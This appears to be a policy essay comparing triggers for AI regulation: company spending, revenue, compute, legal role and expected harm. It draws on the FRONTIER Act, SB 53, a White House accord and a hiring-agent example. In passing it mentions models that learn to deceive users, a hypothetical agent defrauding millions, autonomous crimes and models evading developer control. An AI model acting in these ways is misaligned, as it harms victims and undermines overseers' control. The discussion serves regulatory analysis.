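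Other harms aren't covered by any of the layers. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". If an agent defrauded two million people of $1,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might count two million incidents. Laws on decisions about people wouldn't cover the fraud either, because the agent decides nothing about its victims' jobs, homes or credit. The thief who stole credentials with a coding chatbot wouldn't be covered either. Criminal law covers both cases, but mostly after the money or passwords have been stolen.

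### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should depend mainly on who develops the AI. The rules would govern how large developers train, test, secure and use their models. The paper's sample definition uses spending as the trigger. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the definition includes planned spending, the rules could apply before a training run begins.

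Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that models change too fast to make a good legal target. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved mainly by reasoning for longer, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many leading models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. They also list questions that must be resolved under any compute rule, such as whether a developer should count a failed experiment or a run that crashed and restarted from a saved copy, and whether a small model is covered if it is built to a more efficient design that a covered model invented. A spending rule avoids these questions but raises others about which salaries and chips count as AI research.

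Deciding what legally counts as "a model" is difficult even without a compute threshold. If developers must publish a safety report for each new model, lawyers have to decide whether further training or a new set of tools makes an old model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each covered company instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models, and report major decisions in between. The company could then decide for itself what counts as a new model.

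Some dangers come from the company developing a model rather than from the model itself. A company might let a spy steal a training method, hire someone who sabotages its security, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a risky release. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. American law regulates many banks by size for that reason, whereas it regulates medicines individually because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

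They also doubt that rules on uses can control frontier risks. A model that deceives people acquires that tendency in training, and its users can rarely detect it. Rules on uses can also be burdensome. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm helps determine who sees the advertisement. This is a fair criticism of that bill, which covered almost anything with a material effect on someone's access to a job, but it applies less to Colorado's 2026 Act, which covers decisions about a particular person.

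A test based on company size also spares small firms, for which paperwork is relatively expensive. GDPR compliance costs decline as firms get larger, according to the abstract of a paper by Mingdong He in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026).

### Revenue, spending and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53 partly follows this approach. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, but it measures what a company sells rather than what it can build. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors, spends it all on training and sells nothing would escape those duties, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

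A bipartisan proposal in Congress uses both measures. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The sponsors developed its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it in July. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts them in three tiers. The amounts are totals for the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

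| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

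The bill's higher tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so the laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even after spending $3 billion. The bill also keeps the compute threshold, so a model like o1-mini might still fall outside a large company's safety framework, which has to cover only frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a mixed trigger like this could be a sensible step towards one based entirely on the company.

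The bill lets a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them, even if better training methods made smaller models dangerous.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

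Meanwhile, six companies have accepted some company-wide duties voluntarily. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four parts:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, during training as well as after release
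- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These commitments resemble the middle range of duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, which includes outside safety auditors and a risk officer who reports to the board. But only signing triggers the accord's duties, so a seventh company could train an equally dangerous model without taking on any of them. A signatory that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and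 Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's text leaves open whether Congress should turn the steps into law.

### Harms from outside the large companies

Companies could try to avoid a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with only five to ten firms at the American frontier. The *FRONTIER Act* addresses the problem by counting a company's affiliates as part of it.

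Small developers are a harder problem. At Ho's best estimate of efficiency gains, a training run costing about $700,000 could in two years match one that takes 10^26 operations today. A company that made such a run would be far below $1 billion in spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for large companies would no longer be enough if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and that they have no very good answer. They mention strict limits on possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without international cooperation. They have more confidence in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack.

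Open-weight models raise the same difficulty even if a large company makes them. The law could require the company to test a model before publishing it, but anyone who then downloads the model can remove its safeguards. A rule for large developers wouldn't cover someone who does this with a few rented chips.

Some deployers create the danger themselves, as the Australian government and Knight Capital did. A threshold of a billion dollars in AI research spending would have covered neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim it would, since they set aside programs that do one narrow task and would leave some rules on uses in place. But a customer can also create a risk with a frontier model by giving an agent a company bank account and no spending limit, and the model's developer may never learn about it.

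### Knowledge and control in the supply chain

The customer with the bank account illustrates a general problem, which Reed and colleagues call a mismatch between responsibility and either knowledge or control. They draw on other scholars' view that it makes sense to hold someone accountable for a risk only if that party knows about it and can control it. No one in an AI supply chain has full knowledge or control of the whole chain.

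Suppose a laboratory trains a model, a software vendor builds a hiring agent on it, and an employer uses the agent to reject the weakest job applications and invite the other applicants to interview. The laboratory may know that its model tends to overlook details in the middle of long documents, but it doesn't know that anyone uses the model to read CVs. The vendor made the agent summarise each application in 100 words before scoring it. The employer knows that experience abroad matters for a particular job, but not that the summary often leaves it out. Together, these could make an applicant with ten years abroad miss out on the job, although none of the three organisations made a choice that looked unreasonable by itself.

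According to Reed and colleagues, companies further down the chain may not learn of a weakness because the supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it, or because a component becomes risky only in combination with someone else's. A duty to share documents helps with the first problem. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models what they can and can't do, and Colorado has a similar rule for decision tools. But documents can't describe a weakness that appears only when the vendor's summary is combined with the employer's job description, so someone has to test the complete system with realistic job applications.

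Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, here the employer, mainly responsible, and give other parties duties based on what they contributed, what they knew and what they could have prevented. This counts against placing every duty on the laboratory just because it is the largest company, or on the employer, which can't retrain the model and may not be allowed to inspect it.

### Rules triggered by expected harm

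Compute, revenue and legal role are all proxies for harm, so some drafters have tried to write the harm itself into the trigger. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Under the draft, the government could seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

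The *FRONTIER Act* has a similar test for emergency orders, but its definition of harm also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as theft that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". Autonomy is therefore also part of the definition. If a thief approved each of the model's steps, the part about crimes might not apply, and the government would have to rely on another part.

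Neither test uses expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose an evaluator thinks one model has a 1% chance of helping to cause $150 billion of damage, and another has a 90% chance of helping to cause $900 million. The expected losses are $1.5 billion and $810 million. The second model falls outside both tests because the damage is below $1 billion, however likely it is. Whether the tests cover the first model depends on whether a 1% chance counts as "foreseeable" and "imminent", and neither word has a numerical threshold.

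A trigger based on harm also depends on someone looking for evidence of harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if developers come under the rules only when a danger is found, they have a reason not to investigate. Both bills reduce this problem by requiring outside evaluators to assess models and to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. A harm test works better for deciding when to issue an emergency order than for deciding which developers the rules cover.

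The bills differ in how the government could act on such a report. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the Commerce Secretary could order a model suspended, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods, and the developer could challenge the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge first. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that the judge would have to consider the harm blocking a model would do, but not the harm releasing it might do. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it. Hashim adds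 that the company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state law "not precise enough".

### One hiring agent in Berlin and Denver

The hiring agent shows how these rules combine. Suppose the employer is a German company with offices in Berlin and Denver, and nobody checks the agent's rejections. The laboratory is American, has revenue of $5 billion, signed the White House accord and trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

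| Trigger | Rule | Who must do what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | EU AI Act, systemic risk | The laboratory tests the model, reduces systemic risks, secures the model and reports serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later |
| Capability and company revenue | California's SB 53 | The laboratory publishes a safety framework and reports critical incidents | 1 January 2026 |
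| Signature | White House accord | The laboratory hires an outside auditor (voluntary) | 31 December 2026 |
| Autonomy and legal role | GDPR, Article 22 | The employer needs a legal ground for automated rejections and must let applicants contest them | 25 May 2018 |
| Legal role | Colorado's 2026 Act | The vendor supplies documentation; the employer gives notice, explains rejections and offers correction and, where commercially reasonable, human review | 1 January 2027 |
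| Legal role | EU AI Act, Annex III | The vendor manages risks, documents and registers the agent and designs it for human oversight; the employer assigns competent overseers, keeps logs and informs applicants | 2 December 2027 |

None of the laboratory's duties concerns hiring. Colorado's law lets an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects in Denver in January 2027 ask for an explanation. Under the GDPR, an applicant rejected in Berlin the same day can already demand that a person review the decision, but the AI Act's rules on hiring systems won't apply for another 11 months. If the Berlin office runs recruitment for both cities, the Denver applicants may have GDPR rights too, because the GDPR can apply to a company's European office wherever the applicants live.

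Changing one fact at a time shows which duties depend on it. If the vendor switches to a model that a small company trained with 10^24 operations, the duties based on the compute thresholds and the accord no longer apply, although the Commission could still designate the model. The employer's duties stay the same, and so does the risk of a wrong rejection, unless the new model has a different error rate.

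If the employer instead has a recruiter approve each rejection, Article 22 may no longer apply. After the SCHUFA judgment, that depends on whether the recruiter makes a real decision or draws strongly on the agent's score. Colorado's law could still apply if the score materially influenced the result. The agent would still be high-risk under the AI Act because it profiles applicants.

The *FRONTIER Act* would override state laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, but preserve state rules on how people use and deploy AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The laboratory would report to the federal government instead of California, and the rejected applicant in Denver would keep the right to an explanation.
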